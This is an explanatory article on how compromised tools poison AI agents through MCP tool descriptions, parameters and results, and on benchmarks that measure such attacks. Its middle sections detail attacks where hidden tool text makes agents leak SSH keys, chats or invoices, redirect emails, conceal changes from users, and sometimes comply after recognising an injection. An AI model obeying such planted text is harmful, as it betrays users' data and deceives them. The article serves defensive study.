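# Protecting AI models from compromised tools

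## How tool text reaches the model

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools are ordinary programs that search the web, query databases, send email, move money or run code. Many come from outside parties unknown to both the user and the model's maker. Each tool has a written description, and each call returns a result, usually also as text. The descriptions and results go into the model's context, which is all the text the model can see when it chooses its next action.

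Whoever controls a tool has some control over what the model reads. A malicious or compromised tool can insert instructions or false data that misdirect the agent's later steps, including its use of other tools that work as intended. Defences draw partly on older software security (checking who published a program, limiting which files and networks it can reach) and partly on methods specific to language models, such as keeping a tool's text away from the step where the model decides what to do.

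### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up the weather in New York and email it to a colleague. The assistant has a weather tool and an email tool from two different providers, and the application around the model has already placed both tools' descriptions in the model's context. The model writes a call to the weather tool with "New York" as the location. The model doesn't run the tool itself, so the application passes the call to the weather provider's program and adds the reply, "72°F, partly cloudy", to the context. The model then writes a call to the email tool with the colleague's address and a sentence about the weather. The email program returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply telling the user that the email was sent.

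Although nothing goes wrong here, text from the weather provider ends up in an email that another provider's tool sent. If the weather provider had returned a wrong temperature, the email would have included it.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, describe this loop with two formulas. The first gives the next action:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta\left(m_t, \{d_\kappa\}_{\kappa \in \mathcal{K}}\right)$$

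The subscript $t$ counts the steps. The action $a_t$ is either a reply to the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool and its input. The planner $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with trained weights $\theta$. The state $m_t$ holds the conversation so far, including earlier actions and results. $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of the agent's tools, $d_\kappa$ is the description of tool $\kappa$, and the braces denote the set of all these descriptions. The sign $\sim$ means that the model samples the action from a probability distribution, so the same inputs can lead to different actions on different runs, which is enough to make one clean test run weak evidence of safety.

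The second formula gives the new state:

$$m_{t+1} = f(m_t, a_t, y_{t+1})$$

Here $y_{t+1}$ is what the tool returned (empty if the agent called none), and $f$ is the rule the application uses to update the state. In a simple agent, $f$ appends the call and its result to the transcript. In the weather example, $m_1$ holds the user's request, $a_1$ is the weather call, $y_2$ is the reply about 72 degrees, and $m_2$ holds all three. Given $m_2$ and the two descriptions, the model draws $a_2$, the email.

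The first formula includes the descriptions of all visible tools at every step, so the description of a tool that the agent never calls is still an input to every decision. A tool's result enters through the second formula, after a call, and then becomes part of the state for later steps. Shi and colleagues model an attack on descriptions as a change to $d_\kappa$ alone. The tool's code is unchanged, so the tool still returns correct answers and would pass any test of whether it works.

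### Hosts, clients and servers

Most agents now connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits when they announced the current revision, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three roles. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a code editor. It manages permissions and assembles the model's context. A server, or tool server, is a program that offers one or more tools, either on the user's machine or over the internet. A client is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server. The weather assistant would have one host, two clients and two servers.

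Tool text reaches the model mostly through two exchanges between the client and the server. In the first, the client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. A tool definition consists mainly of a name, a description and a parameter schema, which is a formal list of the inputs the tool accepts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool much like the one above. In the second exchange, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the inputs the model has chosen, and the server returns a tool result.

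The protocol is designed to keep servers apart. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This protects the user's data from the servers, but it does little to protect the model from the text they send. The host combines the context from all its clients, so text from servers that are isolated from one another ends up in the same model's context. A weather server with no connection to the email server can still send text to the model that operates both.

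### Three entry points

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, identify three places where text written by a server enters the context.

| Text | Exchange that delivers it | When the model uses it | In the weather example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | `tools/list` | While planning | "Get current weather information for a location" |
| Parameter schema | `tools/list` | While filling in arguments | "City name or zip code" |
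| Result | `tools/call` | After the call | 72°F, partly cloudy |

A tool's description is free text with no limit on its length or content. Shaikh and Montaruli read the code of twelve frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, and found that the frameworks pass the description to the model verbatim, with no deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Each parameter in the schema can also carry a description in ordinary language. The model receives the tool's description and schema together, often before the user has asked for anything.

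Tool poisoning places instructions to the model in any field of a tool definition, and result injection places them in a tool's result. A server can also return a silent false result, which looks normal and contains wrong data but no instructions, so a filter that looks for suspicious commands won't detect it.

Results can also include images, audio, links to files and structured data. Error messages can reach the model too, since the specification recommends that clients pass on a tool's execution errors so that the model can correct its call. A server may declare a fixed format for its output, which reduces the room for arbitrary text but does not eliminate it. In one of the specification's examples, the temperature and humidity must be numbers, but the field for weather conditions accepts any string. Servers can also supply documents and prompt templates through other exchanges, and that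 text can reach the model's context in much the same way.

### Documentation and commands

A tool description is meant to change what the model does. A good one specifies when to use the tool, how to write a date, or which other tool to call first. For example, a bank may legitimately include an instruction to verify the user's identity before using its transfer tool, and Shi and colleagues point out that many references from one tool to another are similarly harmless. An attacker can word a malicious instruction to call another tool in the same way. The difference is whether the user would want the extra step, which the model can't determine from the description's wording alone.

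MCP depends on models acting on text from servers. For example, the specification includes an error message that a departure date must be in the future, which is sent so that the model will choose another date. Many tools would be unusable if models had to disregard every instruction from a tool.

The model also has no separate channel for commands. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results as one sequence of text. Developers can mark the source of each part and train a model to give some parts less authority, but this training only makes the model less likely to obey the wrong part. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) wrote that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker has embedded. In Shaikh and Montaruli's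 tests, attacks succeeded in 22.9% of runs overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model.

### Four kinds of corruption

A tool may be malicious from the start. The attacker writes a server, publishes it and waits for people to install it, and needs no other access. Shaikh and Montaruli assume such an attacker, who controls the server's descriptions, schemas and results but cannot touch the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the framework's code or the model's weights. The hostile text may be there when the user first connects, so inspecting the server then might find it.

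Inspecting a tool before approval does not protect against what security writers call a rug pull, in which the operator alters a harmless tool after the user has approved it. In its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that also used a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The agent then exposed the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server. The NSA adds that an approved server can often change its capabilities without the user approving it again.

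An attacker can also compromise an honest developer's tool by taking over its server, or by tampering with its package or another package it depends on. The developer's good reputation offers no protection and may even help the attacker. The NSA describes a related weakness in software that looks up tools by name in public registries, where an attacker who registers a matching name can get their own code loaded in place of the real tool. The Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group lists supply-chain integrity among its topics, along with whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason for re-approval or a security event.

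In the remaining case, the tool and its server are both sound, but the tool passes on hostile content from somewhere else. For example, a calendar tool returns an event whose description contains an attacker's instructions, as in a demonstration that the MCP maintainers mention in their March post. This is the usual form of indirect prompt injection. An attacker who writes a calendar event controls only one field of one result, whereas one who controls the calendar server can write the tool's definition and every result, and can make false results agree with one another.

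Protecting an agent from compromised tools means dealing with malicious, altered and hijacked tools. Content that tools relay also matters, because researchers built many existing defences to handle it, and these defences often treat tool definitions as trustworthy. Shi and colleagues tested five existing defences, several of them designed against prompt injection, on poisoned tool descriptions, and attacks still succeeded at a high rate.

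An attacker sometimes has a more direct method than sending text to the model. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, a malicious server that the host starts on the user's own machine can already run any code, and the standard local connection "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not restrict which files, networks and system functions the program can reach. Such a server could copy the files itself. Sending text to the model matters most when the server is remote or confined, or when the attacker wants something that requires another tool's credentials, as the WhatsApp messages did.

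### What the specification leaves to others

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels that a server uses to describe a tool, for example as one that only reads data. The specification's overview page applies the same caution to descriptions of tool behaviour more generally. The maintainers let each client decide which servers to trust, and they observed in March that most clients trust a server because the user has installed it. Those clients would therefore trust a malicious server as soon as the user added it.

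The same overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", wording that already appeared in the first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024). It is hard to see how the protocol could enforce them, since it defines the format of messages and a poisoned description still fits that format.

In the specification, "must" and "should" carry their formal force only in capital letters. Servers MUST sanitise their tools' outputs, while clients only SHOULD validate results before passing them to the model. The specification therefore places the firm obligation on the party that may be hostile and only recommends that the client check the results. Human approval of tool calls is also a SHOULD. The overview page says that hosts must obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but this "must" is in lower case and so lacks formal force.

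The July revision also moved more material into the context. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of sessions, which had let a server remember a client between calls. A server that still needs this memory now returns a handle, a short string that identifies, for example, a shopping basket, and the model passes it back in later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that anyone who can insert or read that string can exploit it, and that enforcement has shifted from the protocol to developers. The risk applies to servers that accept the handle alone as proof of permission. The specification advises servers that authenticate their users to check the caller's authorisation on every call, in which case a stolen handle alone should not give access.

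The NSA is stricter than the specification. It recommends that operators treat every tool output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a component they have already vetted. This covers the hijacked server and the relayed calendar event, which would both get past a rule that exempted trusted servers.

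## How one corrupted tool changes later decisions

In the weather example, the weather tool's description was still in the context when the model wrote the email, so it was an input to the choice of recipient and wording:

$$a_2 \sim \pi_\theta\left(m_2, \{d_{\text{weather}}, d_{\text{email}}\}\right)$$

If the provider rewrites $d_{\text{weather}}$ while $m_2$ and $d_{\text{email}}$ stay the same, and the probabilities of the possible email calls change, then text from the weather tool has changed how the model uses the email tool. This is cross-tool influence. Some of it is harmless and even useful. For example, a description stating that temperatures are in Fahrenheit should affect an email about the weather to a colleague in Paris.

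An instruction in a tool's result can influence the agent's use of other tools in the same way, but only after the agent makes the call that returns it. The instruction then stays in the transcript.

The agent's own actions also become part of the state. If a poisoned tool description causes the agent to send one email to the wrong recipient, the record stays in the transcript, and the model may treat it as a precedent even after someone has removed the description.

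### The first disclosures

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents. The company ran two experiments on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

In the first attack, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool had an extra text parameter, and its description contained an instruction to fill that parameter with private files from the user's computer. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and passed their contents to the server. The files included an SSH key, which is used for logging in to other machines, and a settings file that often holds credentials for other tool servers. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full input, so the user could not see the key.

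That attack worked only if the agent called the corrupted tool. In the second experiment, Cursor also had a trusted server with an email tool, and the adding tool's description contained a rule for using the email tool. The agent then sent all emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs called this shadowing. In the interaction log, the changed recipient appeared only in the arguments of the email call. The company noted that if the attacker also altered the description after approval, the malicious server might never appear in the log, because the agent would call only trusted tools.

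Luca Beurer-Kellner, one of the company's two authors, explained the result in a personal post. Most clients combine all tool descriptions into one prompt, which the model treats as part of its standing instructions. A sentence about email therefore has much the same effect whichever tool's description contains it.

Later that month, the security consultancy Trail of Bits pointed out in *Jumping the line* that a client fetches a server's tool definitions as soon as it connects, so the server can affect the model before the agent has used any of its tools. In the company's test, a tool description contained an instruction to put an extra command before every shell command. The extra command let any account on the machine read and change the user's files. The applications and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools.

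A corrupted tool's influence on later decisions weakens two of MCP's protections. Asking for consent before each tool call guards against the tool about to be called, but the corrupted tool may be a different one. Isolating servers from each other doesn't stop the influence either, because it spreads through the model they share. A user can still refuse a call that looks wrong, but Trail of Bits doubts that this helps much in practice, because people often consult an assistant about things they don't know well, and many code editors let users turn off approval for commands.

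An attacker can also delay the effect. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool description that changes nothing until the user types a common phrase. The model then sends the attacker the conversation so far. The trigger could instead be the appearance of valuable data, such as a password-like key or a financial identifier. Someone who tries out a new tool for an afternoon may never trigger the attack.

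### The WhatsApp demonstration

In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025), Invariant Labs combined shadowing with a change after approval. The agent used two servers. The trusted one, whatsapp-mcp, could list the user's chats, check for new messages and send messages from the user's account. The attacker's server offered a single tool that returned a fact of the day. It had no access to WhatsApp and no connection to the trusted server.

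| Stage | Attacker's server | Agent | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launch | Sends a harmless description | Adds it to the context | A trivia tool to approve |
| Second launch | Sends a new description with instructions about WhatsApp's sending tool | Adds it without asking again | No notice of the change |
| User looks at chats | Receives no call | Calls WhatsApp's listing tool, and the chats enter the state | The chats |
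| User sends a message | Receives no call | Calls WhatsApp's sending tool with a different recipient and the chats added to the text | A dialog that seems to show a short greeting |

In the NSA's summary, the tool's description changes after the server's second "usage", which could suggest that the agent had called the trivia tool. In Invariant Labs' own, more precise account, the server changed the description on its second launch, and the agent never needed to call the tool. Some clients showed users the description at installation but did not report later changes, a gap that pinning is meant to close.

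The trusted server released the messages because the request was valid. The server had access to the user's account, the call came from the client the user had set up, and the tool is designed to send text to phone numbers. The isolation that protects the user's data also hid the attack, because it kept the server from receiving the description that had shaped the request. WhatsApp's encryption did not help because it protects messages on their way to the recipient, who was now the attacker.

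The only remaining check was the user, whom Cursor asked to confirm the message. The dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number, which is hard to check for anyone who relies on a contact list. The message seemed to contain only a greeting, because the chat history was further along the same line, past the right-hand edge, and the dialog did not show a scrollbar. Even a careful user would have had little reason to suspect the message.

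Invariant Labs added that sandboxing the malicious server would have made no difference, since the attack used only the server's text. The attack did depend on the user's behaviour, because the chat history leaked only if the agent had already listed the chats, and so had them in its context, before the user sent a message. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, reported successful runs but no success rate. Its demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible in the clients of early 2025, but not how often it would succeed.

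Two days later the company added an experiment without a malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the chat-listing tool returned that message, the agent followed the instructions and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder, and the researchers had to adapt their text to the data around it. They suggested this was because training may teach models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the context. If they are right, an attacker who controls a server, and so can write its tool descriptions, has a further advantage over one who can only plant content in its results.

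### Borrowed authority

In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program tricked into misusing its authority by someone who lacks that authority. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term to agents with several tools. A malicious component does not need its own access to files or email, because the model can call other tools that have it.

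*Trivial Trojans* (Croce and South, 2025) describes an attack involving a weather server and a banking server. The weather server could not query the banking server itself, but its operator could get the assistant to do so and then obtain the data. Croce and South conclude that installing any server gives it access to the data of all the others. This overstates the typical case, since the model may ignore the instruction or the user may refuse the call, but it is a sensible assumption when deciding which tools to connect. A weather tool poses much more risk to an agent that can see a bank account than to one that can only look up restaurants.

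Reviewing each server separately will miss this danger, because it comes from combining the weather server's permissions, which look harmless, with the banking server's, which look justified. *Compositional Threat Analysis* therefore argues for isolating individual capabilities and data flows so that, for example, a secret obtained through one tool is not automatically passed to another.

Tools that an attacker could exploit this way are common. In *Les Dissonances*, Li and Liao (2025) studied attacks in which a malicious tool first diverts the normal sequence of tool calls and then collects or corrupts the information that other tools handle. Their scanner tested 66 real tools from the repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents, and found 75% of them vulnerable. This figure is the share of tools that another tool could exploit, not the share that were malicious.

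*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of MCP servers exposed at least one exploitable tool. This percentage is not comparable to the previous one, because this study counted servers instead. Among the types of server it examined, those for software development and testing ranked highest for their ability to collect private data in an attack, and communication and email servers ranked highest for their ability to send it out. An email tool can send out private data even if it has no bug, because its purpose is to send text to other people.

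Cross-tool influence makes it hard to tell which tool is at fault. As Shi and colleagues point out, a malicious step may use a legitimate tool. A defence that disabled whichever tool the agent had misused would have removed WhatsApp and kept the trivia tool. Searching each description for the names of other tools would flag harmless references and miss descriptions that influence how the agent uses other tools without naming them, for example through general statements about how to do a certain kind of task.

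### The wrong stock

A corrupted tool definition can do damage without a second tool or any private data. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example among its 245 test tasks, each of which contains one attack. The user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, whose stock symbol is JNJ. The attacker has altered the definition of a financial tool, so the agent makes a sound plan but carries it out on the wrong company, requesting TSLA, the symbol for Tesla.

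A reviewer reading the log would see the expected tool and sequence of steps, with a different symbol in one argument. If the tool returned accurate figures for Tesla, checking them against another source would reveal no error. The figures remain in the state, so if the user then asks for a chart or a comparison with another company, the agent may pass Tesla's numbers to tools that work correctly.

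Models responded to this attack differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the substituted symbol. Kimi K2 detected a risk and refused to call any tool, which stopped the attack but left the user without an answer. Grok 4 noticed the problem, used the correct symbol, JNJ, and completed the task. Its response shows that the context contained enough information to correct the mistake, because the user had specified the company. One example is not enough to rank these models, which date from 2025.

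A simple comparison often won't reveal that a tool's output is corrupted. In an example from *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), an agent asks for Emma's passkey and a malicious tool returns John's. A correct database query then lists the doors John can open as the doors Emma can open.

### Four kinds of harm

A corrupted tool may cause a data leak, an unauthorised action or a wrong answer, and its influence may spread to other agents. Operators need to know which of these each control can stop.

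Data can leak through a trusted tool, as in the WhatsApp case, or through the corrupted tool itself. Microsoft (2026) describes the second route in a scenario about a finance team. The team's agent has access to a database of approved vendors, an email connector and an outside service that checks the bank details on invoices. An update adds hidden instructions to the service's description. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent retrieves the last thirty unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its call to the service. The service returns a plausible validation and passes the summary to the attacker.

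Each step in the scenario is within the agent's permissions. The analyst may view the records, and the team has approved the service as a destination. A rule allowing messages only to known recipients could have stopped the WhatsApp leak, but it would not stop this one, because the service is an approved recipient. The operator would have to check what data the call contains. Microsoft says attackers used similar techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it does not name any affected organisation.

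An unauthorised action may cause harm even if it sends no data out. The extra shell command in the Trail of Bits test exposed the user's files to anyone else with an account on the machine. Requiring approval for such commands can help if the user sees and understands the whole command. Some actions, such as sending an email, are impossible to undo.

Wrong answers can cause harm when people act on them. An investor who is given Tesla's figures as Johnson & Johnson's may make a bad trade, even though the agent stayed within its permissions. Trail of Bits also describes hypothetical scenarios in which a poisoned description leads a model to write code with subtle security flaws or leave important warnings out of a summary for engineers. Limits on files, networks and recipients would do little to prevent these harms, because the agent needs no extra access to give bad advice.

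The influence can also pass to other agents. The NSA warns that when one agent's output becomes another's input, the second agent may mistake information for an instruction. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes attack chains of this kind that the security specialist Sayed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated. An injected instruction enters one component, which passes it on as an ordinary work request. The next agent may check the request less strictly than outside input because it comes from a trusted internal component.

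By then the second agent may have no record that the request began as text from an outside tool. Antipov recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted input and requiring separate authorisation for sensitive actions. That requirement would still apply when the record of the request's origin has been lost.

### Why the user notices nothing

An attacker who wants to stay undetected has good reason to let the user's task finish. The programmer Willison illustrated this with a version of the number-adding tool whose code sends the stolen data to an outside address and then returns the correct sum. A user who checked the tool's arithmetic would find it reliable.

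A real case in September 2025 worked similarly, although it used malicious code and did not need to mislead the model. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security company Koi Security found that an email package called postmark-mcp had been harmless for fifteen releases. The next version added one line that secretly copied every email to an attacker. The emails still went out as usual.

Poisoned text can achieve the same effect because the user's request remains in the context alongside the attacker's instruction. The model can often follow both by adding a step to its work or an argument to a tool call it was already going to make. It then writes its final reply from that context. The tool descriptions in Invariant Labs' experiments also included instructions to hide the change from the user. An agent's summary of its actions is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong.

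Sometimes a task appears finished when it isn't. In the email experiment, the message went to the attacker, so the intended recipient would not have received it unless the attacker forwarded it. The email tool could still return an accurate confirmation that a message had been sent, so the user might not learn of the problem until a colleague asked why the email had never arrived.

Zong and colleagues distinguish stealth attacks, which pursue the attacker's goal without alerting the user, from disruption attacks, which make the task fail. They score the user's task and the attacker's goal separately because a test that recorded only whether the agent finished its work would count a successful data theft as a pass.

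Evidence of a stealth attack is usually in the details of the tool calls. In both the email and WhatsApp experiments, the full arguments contained the wrong recipient, so an operator who logged them could have found the misdirected messages. Finding the cause would also require the tool definitions that were in the model's context at the time. Invariant Labs notes that a malicious server can limit its attack to a short period or to particular users, so an investigator who requests the definition later may receive the harmless version.

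## Measuring how easily an agent is misled

An agent's summary may leave out an attack, so testers have to examine its tool calls and their effects. They usually connect the agent to a corrupted tool, give it an ordinary task, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent takes the action the attacker intended. In some studies, a harmful call counts as a success as soon as the model writes it. In others, it counts only once a program carries it out or the attacker receives something. The same agent can therefore have very different rates in two studies.

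### A planted secret and a monitored address

Shaikh and Montaruli designed their July 2026 test to tell these outcomes apart. On one computer, they set up a folder containing a made-up secret with a unique marker. A legitimate tool server gave the agent three tools for handling files and two for exchanging data with web addresses. A malicious server supplied the poisoned tools. The "attacker's address" was the researchers' own small web server, which logged every request it received.

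In each run, the agent was connected to both tool servers and received a harmless request from the user. The researchers wrote 45 attack scenarios, most of them based on published techniques, and tried each one on 18 models through 12 frameworks, for a total of 9,720 combinations. The baseline, counted as one of the 12, was OpenAI's programming interface without a framework.

Two checks determined whether an attack had worked. The first examined every tool call the framework had sent, looking for the attacker's address, the secret's marker or an attempt to read the planted file. The second searched the log of the attacker's address for requests received during the run. A run counted as vulnerable if either check found something. If the model wrote a harmful call but the framework never sent it, the run counted as resistant.

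*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) explains why the second check is valuable. It examines how a fully reproducible test can still report an outcome that its own labels partly define. For example, if a tester labels a tool malicious and counts every call to it as a successful attack, the test would record harm even if the call did nothing. A log at the attacker's address is harder to misread because it shows whether a request arrived.

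Shaikh and Montaruli also ran every combination twice. The overall success rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but 6.5% of the combinations received a different verdict the second time. An average over hundreds of runs is therefore more stable than the verdict on a single combination.

### From a bad call to a stolen secret

Of the 9,720 combinations, the researchers skipped 268, and another 237 ended in errors. They counted 2,113 of the rest as vulnerable:

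$$\frac{2{,}113}{9{,}720 - 268 - 237} = \frac{2{,}113}{9{,}215} \approx 22.9\%$$

This is the study's headline figure, but it covers outcomes of very different severity.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of vulnerable runs | Share of scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the monitored address | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the address without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
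| The framework sent a suspicious call, but nothing reached the address | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Quoting 22.9% as the rate of theft overstates the verified thefts about eightfold, but the 2.8% figure is probably too low. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools recorded the call and returned a dummy reply without contacting any address, so the log would have stayed empty even if the agent had included the secret. In a real attack, the attacker would run that server and would already have everything in the call.

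In most of the other runs in that row (290), the agent tried to read the planted file but sent nothing out. Reading a file harms nobody by itself, but it puts the contents into the agent's context, where a later instruction could use them.

The 22.9% figure is more useful than the 2.8% for choosing a model, because it measures how often the agent began to act for the attacker. The 2.8% is closer to a minimum estimate of the damage in this setup, where the agent had a tool that could send data to any web address and no one reviewed its tool calls.

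### Model and framework

The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework. The table gives the attack success rate for all 18 models.

| Provider | Models and attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
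| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
| Others | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1%; GLM-5, 24.3%; Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8%; Amazon Nova Pro, 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5 failed in 2 of its 465 scored runs and Amazon Nova Pro in 245 of 493. Fable 5's result excludes runs in which the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model wrote anything. Counting those runs as successful attacks would raise its failure rate to 13.5%, though a blocked request sends nothing to an attacker.

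By contrast, nine of the twelve frameworks had rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was OpenAI's interface without a framework, at 25.3%, which is consistent with the lack of any intentional defence in the frameworks' code. Similarly, *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites a study in which the scaffold, the software around the model, explained only 0.5% of the variance.

For an individual model, the choice of framework can matter much more than it does in these averages. For Llama 4 Maverick, the attack success rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the same nine frameworks, and the median spread for a model was 10.2 points. Some frameworks evidently make an attack easier on one model and harder on another, so the effects cancel out when all models are pooled. An operator should therefore test the exact combination of model and framework they plan to use.

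### Three unusual frameworks

AG2, a framework for multi-agent systems, had the lowest rate at 4.6%, and no request reached the monitored address in any of its runs. The models still wrote the harmful calls, but AG2's executor, which carries out tool calls, rarely completed the outgoing ones. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as a secure choice, since connecting the tools to the executor differently would let the calls through.

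Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, and the reason was a rule about names. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the malicious server offered a tool with the same name as a legitimate one. Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with one name, so 250 runs ended before the model received anything, and the researchers counted them as resistant. Without those runs, the rate is

$$\frac{123}{742 - 250} = \frac{123}{492} = 25.0\%$$

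which is in line with the nine similar frameworks. The comparison is rough, because the remaining scenarios are a different mix, but it suggests that Pydantic AI offered little protection against an attacker who picked an unused name.

The researchers' setup also affected the results of name clashes. For five other frameworks, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, they merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version of any duplicate, because the connecting software would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. In ordinary use, some of those attacks might have failed with an error or left the legitimate tool in place.

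Smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. Its agents act by writing Python code, and the framework presents each tool as a Python object with its description attached as documentation. Shaikh and Montaruli argue that this bypasses training that taught models to be careful with tool definitions in the usual structured format, but they did not test that explanation separately. The framework also checks tool calls very little, which may account for part of the difference.

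### Recognising an attack and carrying it out

Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in only 10 runs, but in 4 of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and made the harmful call anyway. Four runs are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a model's warning does not prove it stopped. An application could use such a warning to halt the run if it reads the model's text before sending the call.

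Models resisted without a warning much more often than with one. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted in 522 runs but explicitly refused and cited the poisoned description in 223, one of the highest counts of any model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly refused in just 17 of its 453 resistant runs. An operator who waits for the agent to report a bad tool may therefore keep that tool connected for a long time, and the attack could succeed if the operator later changes models.

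### The 2025 benchmarks

The most widely cited earlier figure comes from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 45 real MCP servers with a total of 353 tools and, for each test, added one poisoned tool to a server's list. They then gave the model a harmless request and recorded which tool call it wrote. Across 20 model configurations, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

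The 2025 version of the paper reports 1,312 test cases, although its breakdown by type of attack adds up to 1,497. In the version published in March 2026, Wang, Gao and colleagues report 1,348. The highest success rate is the same in both.

MCPTox measured whether the model would write the attacker's call, without executing it. Its 72.8% is therefore a poor match for Shaikh and Montaruli's 22.9%, which is an average over all their models and counts an attack only if the framework sent the call. The 49.7% for their worst model is a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues were looking for misuse of legitimate tools, so they also counted a run as a failed attack if the model called the poisoned tool itself. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failed attacks, and many operators would not want to count them as safe.

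Attacks succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases on average, when they kept the expected call but changed one of its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. The rate was 26.7% when the poisoned description instead called for an additional action during a related task. A changed argument is harder to notice because the call still fits the user's request. A year later, Shaikh and Montaruli similarly found that attacks through a tool's parameters had the highest success rate of any class they tested, at 51.9%.

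Wang and colleagues also showed that a test for one entry point can be useless for another. They took attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark that hides instructions in tool results, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against the small model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for tool descriptions. The older attacks contained a command but didn't specify when to carry it out, so the model mostly ignored them. An agent that passes a prompt injection test built around web pages or emails may therefore still be vulnerable to a poisoned tool description.

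Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI tests, includes *MCPTox*, a version of the benchmark that anyone can run. It uses another model to judge the results, so its figures may not exactly match the original ones.

MCP-SafetyBench (Zong et al., ICLR 2026) used longer tasks. Agents could take up to 20 steps on each of the 245 tasks, using real servers, and each of the 13 models tried every task three times. Attack success ranged from 29.8% for Qwen3-235B to 48.2% for o4-mini. These rates include attacks through the user's input or the host application, which made up about a quarter of the total and didn't involve compromised tools. Attacks through the host were by far the most successful, at 81.9% on average.

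Among the tool-poisoning attacks, those that redirected the agent to a different tool succeeded 70.6% of the time, and the other kinds averaged 19.1%. An overall rate therefore depends partly on how many attacks of each kind the testers included, and a benchmark with more redirection attacks would have made all 13 models look worse.

Zong and colleagues also tried adding a short safety prompt to the user's request. The average attack success rate fell only from 39.9% to 38.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt helped against some attacks, such as those meant to steal credentials, but the success rate rose by 9.4 points for attacks using malicious tools with names similar to trusted ones.

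### Are more capable models easier to mislead?

Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible, because the attack exploits their skill at following instructions. This is plausible, since a weak model may resist by accident if it overlooks a condition buried in a tool description or fails to complete the extra step.

Their evidence comes mainly from the Qwen3 family, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. Turning it on raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points at every model size. The effect of size is less clear. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, so attacks succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter model than the 8-billion one, and less often against the largest model than the next largest.

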